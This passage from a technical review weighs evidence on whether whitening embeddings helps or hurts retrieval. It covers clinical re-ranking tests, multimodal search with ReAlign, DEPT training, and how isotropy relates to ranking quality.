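Grouping the models by their actual training mostly supports Mikkelsen's conclusion that retrieval training determines how a model responds to whitening. All five models without retrieval training gained between 0.16 and 0.21, and six of the eight configurations with it lost between 0.02 and 0.05. Mikkelsen describes one tier of models without retrieval training that gain between 0.066 and 0.304, and another of retrieval-trained models that lose. These tiers are not evidence for the conclusion, because Mikkelsen assigned models to them by how they responded to whitening. The first tier also includes E5-Mistral, which has retrieval training and accounts for both the smallest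 and largest gains.

E5-Mistral is an exception. It scored 0.318 when used as its developers recommend, with an instruction and the last token's vector, which is less than half its score with averaging and no instruction. A setup mistake could cause such a low score, and whitening might partly repair the damage. Large coordinates could also explain it, since E5-Mistral was also an exception in the nineteen-metric study. A mean offset is less likely, since the average cosine between its document embeddings here was a modest 0.546.

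Retrieval training helped far more than whitening. BGE-base has the same architecture as BERT-base but is trained for retrieval, and whitening closed about a third of the 0.62 gap between them. The best result without retrieval training was 0.683, from Phi-3-mini with whitening, well below the 0.798 of BioLORD, the weakest of the six models whose scores fell after whitening.

Mikkelsen cites similar results for code search from Diera, Galke and Scherp, who found that standard whitening improved pretrained code models but harmed contrastively fine-tuned ones.

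### How much the clinical test can show

Ranking 100 candidates is much easier than real search. BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, reached an MRR@10 of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.96 on the three collections. Its average of about 0.92 is higher than that of every configuration in the table, with or without whitening.

The covariance is a bigger concern. Eighty documents can vary in at most 79 directions, but the embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. Mikkelsen added 10⁻⁵ to every variance to avoid dividing by zero. In a direction where the sample has no variance, whitening therefore multiplies a vector's component by 1/√(10⁻⁵), or about 316. BERT's average cosine of 0.926 implies a total variance of about 0.074, or an average of 0.0009 for each of the 79 directions, so whitening typically multiplies components in those directions by only about 32. As a result, directions about which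 the sample has no information get about ten times the weight of the others.

Fitting the transformation on only 80 of the 100 documents could favour the correct answers, because each query's correct document was among the 20 left out, but the system ranked all 100. After centring, the 80 fitted documents have no component in the heavily amplified directions, so a query with a large component in those directions will tend to have low cosines with them. The correct document may then compete mainly with 19 others instead of 99. Mikkelsen found the same pattern of gains and losses after fitting the transformation on the full collections, where this advantage cannot arise, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the size of the gains and losses.

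The results also depended strongly on ε. Varying it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻² shifted the effect of whitening on a model's MRR@10 by up to 0.75, and several models switched between gains and losses. The six configurations that got worse did so at every value of ε, so this harm is one of the firmer findings. Mikkelsen expects ε to matter little with the tens of thousands of documents a hospital would have, but the study does not test whitening at that scale.

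### Search across images and text

Whitening has produced its largest gains in models that generate text from images. In *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings*, Feng, Sheng and colleagues (2025) took four such models that had not been trained for retrieval and averaged their last-layer token vectors into embeddings. They tested these embeddings on M-BEIR, a benchmark in which queries and candidates can be texts, images or both. The score is the share of queries with a correct item in the top five results (top ten for two fashion datasets).

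Averaged over 16 tasks, whitening raised this score from 6.8% to 34.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 6.3% to 33.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 7.6% to 31.8% for PaliGemma2-3B, and from 4.7% to 23.8% for Chameleon-7B. CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained contrastively on images and captions, averaged 32.5% and 37.2%. These were searches of whole collections, some with more than 600,000 candidates, so whitening can help outside re-ranking too.

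One text-only task is to find a Wikipedia paragraph that answers a question. Whitening raised Qwen2-VL's score on this task from 19.0% to 64.6%. CLIP scored 36.2%, but it is a weak baseline because it learned to match images with captions, not questions with answers.

The method, ReAlign, differs from ordinary whitening in two ways. It estimates one mean and covariance for the candidates and another for the queries, using queries from the training set. This suits tasks where queries and candidates differ in kind. ReAlign also blends the covariance Σ with an even spread of the same total variance:

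Σ̂ = (1 − β)Σ + β (tr(Σ)/d) I.

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance and I is the identity matrix. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary whitening, while β = 1 scales every direction by the same factor, so only the centring remains. Performance was best between about 0.1 and 0.6 and fell at both extremes. The drop at β = 1 shows that rescaling the directions helps beyond centring alone, and the drop at β = 0 is consistent with full whitening amplifying noise. Blending adds a smaller gain than whitening itself. In an image-to-caption search, standard ZCA raised Qwen2-VL's top-one accuracy from about 6% to 44.6%, and ReAlign reached 46.9%.

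In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into a large set of recognisable components, and found the 1% of components that contributed most to the raw similarity between images and their captions. Removing the main directions these components span improved retrieval, raising top-one accuracy from 5.6% to 13.2% for Qwen2-VL and from 5.9% to 23.2% for PaliGemma2.

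On four selected tasks, whitened Qwen2-VL averaged 61.7%, compared with 59.3% for GME and 50.4% for VLM2Vec, two versions of Qwen2-VL trained for retrieval. This conflicts with the clinical results, where no correction came close to a well-trained retriever. But each of the three models scored highest on at least one task, and ReAlign used statistics from each task's own candidates and queries. A whitened model can therefore rival some retrieval-trained models on some tasks, but the result doesn't show how GME or VLM2Vec would perform with the same correction.

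### Whitening as part of training

A retriever can also be trained with whitening already in place. In *DEPT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model both to expand queries with extra text and to embed queries and documents. They fitted whitening on the embeddings of 1,024 documents before training and kept it fixed. A penalty during training kept document embeddings close to their original positions, so that an existing search index would remain usable.

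With Qwen3-4B, the full method averaged an nDCG@10 of 50.8 (out of 100) on three collections. Removing whitening lowered the average to 42.1, a larger drop than from removing any other part. Scores fell from 74.4 to 66.3 on SciFact, from 41.1 to 30.6 on ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments, and from 37.0 to 29.4 on NFCorpus, a medical collection. These scores come from a single training run, but a difference of 7 to 11 points on every collection is unlikely to be due to chance.

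The result is harder to apply to ordinary retrievers. Contrastive training usually changes both query and document embeddings, so it can reduce the influence of unhelpful directions by itself. The penalty in DEPT prevents this for document embeddings, so they keep the base model's anisotropy unless whitening removes it.

Whitening seems to compensate for the fixed documents rather than improve on normal training. Without query expansion, DEPT with whitening averaged 42.8, while a baseline that apparently used an ordinary contrastively trained version of the same model averaged 43.4.

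### Isotropy and ranking quality

More isotropic models did not consistently retrieve better in Mikkelsen's comparison of 13 configurations, which suggests that anisotropy is not the main obstacle to retrieval. BioLORD had the lowest average cosine, 0.300, because its training explicitly encourages isotropy. Its MRR@10 was 0.798, compared with 0.872 for BGE-base, whose average cosine was above 0.65. The recommended version of E5-Mistral had the second-lowest cosine and one of the worst scores. Phi-3-mini had the highest cosine, 0.974, but performed best of the five models without retrieval training.

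The participation ratio did better, with a rank correlation with MRR@10 of 0.74 across the 13 configurations. When layers were compared within each model, the median correlation was 0.94 over 11 configurations. In BGE-base, for example, MRR@10 fell from 0.40 in the first layer to 0.11 in the fourth, then reached 0.87 in the last, while the participation ratio rose steeply over the final layers.

Neither correlation shows that spreading the variance improves ranking, since contrastive training can raise both the participation ratio and ranking quality. Whitening also casts doubt on that claim, because it makes the variance more even in BGE-base and GTE-base but worsens their rankings.

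Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *From Topology to Retrieval*, measured the embeddings of 27 models on 11 retrieval datasets using 15 geometric descriptors, including IsoScore, average similarity, effective rank and how well the points form clusters. They then trained a statistical model on the combined descriptors, and it predicted retrieval scores on unseen datasets better than individual measures such as IsoScore did. Retrieval quality therefore has some relation to geometry, but isotropy captures only part of that relation.

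### Possible reasons for the conflict

No published experiment isolates the reason whitening helped ColBERT and RepBERT but hurt most retrieval-trained models in 2026. The following explanations are hypotheses, some better supported than others.

The most likely explanation is that the models from 2022 had learned less from their retrieval training. Contrastive training can adjust how much each direction varies according to how well that direction separates the right documents from the wrong ones, and whitening discards those adjustments. In a base model, whitening discards little that helps retrieval, because the variances reflect what helps to predict words. This would explain the gains in models without retrieval training and the losses in BGE-base and GTE-base. It also fits the earlier finding by Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas that one retrieval model with 768 directions worked best with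 very mild whitening (γ = 0.15).

The weak RepBERT baseline on MS MARCO supports this explanation, but the ColBERT results fit it less well, because whitening helped ColBERT most on MS MARCO, where ColBERT had the most training data and its highest score.

Jung and colleagues' changes to the two models may also have affected the results. They left out ColBERT's final projection layer, which reduces the number of dimensions. That layer multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, so it can shrink directions that distort the cosine, much as whitening does. Leaving it out may have left more distortion for the correction to remove. They also replaced RepBERT's inner product with cosine similarity, which discards any information in the vectors' lengths. Whitening the original models would be a simple way to test whether these changes mattered.

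Differences in the fitting data are a weaker explanation. Taking the statistics from the collection being searched is neither necessary nor sufficient for whitening to help. ColBERT gained 20% on Robust04 with statistics from MS MARCO, while Mikkelsen's retrieval-trained models did worse with statistics from their own collections. The amount of data may matter more, since 80 documents are too few for a reliable covariance, but Ren and colleagues still saw losses with 100,000 sentences.

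Re-ranking tests could also favour whitening, because their candidates are usually all roughly on topic and the model mainly has to tell similar documents apart. As the earlier two-class example showed, whitening can make fine distinctions within a topic easier while making the topics themselves harder to separate. A full search requires both kinds of distinction, and each additional off-topic document makes it more likely that amplified noise will give an irrelevant result a high score.

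The multimodal results show that whitening can still help in full search, but only for models without retrieval training. To test the explanation on a retrieval-trained model, researchers could whiten its embeddings and measure nDCG@10 on both the whole collection and the top 100 documents from a keyword search. If whitening helped only with the 100 documents, a search system could use the original vectors to find candidates and the whitened ones to rank them.
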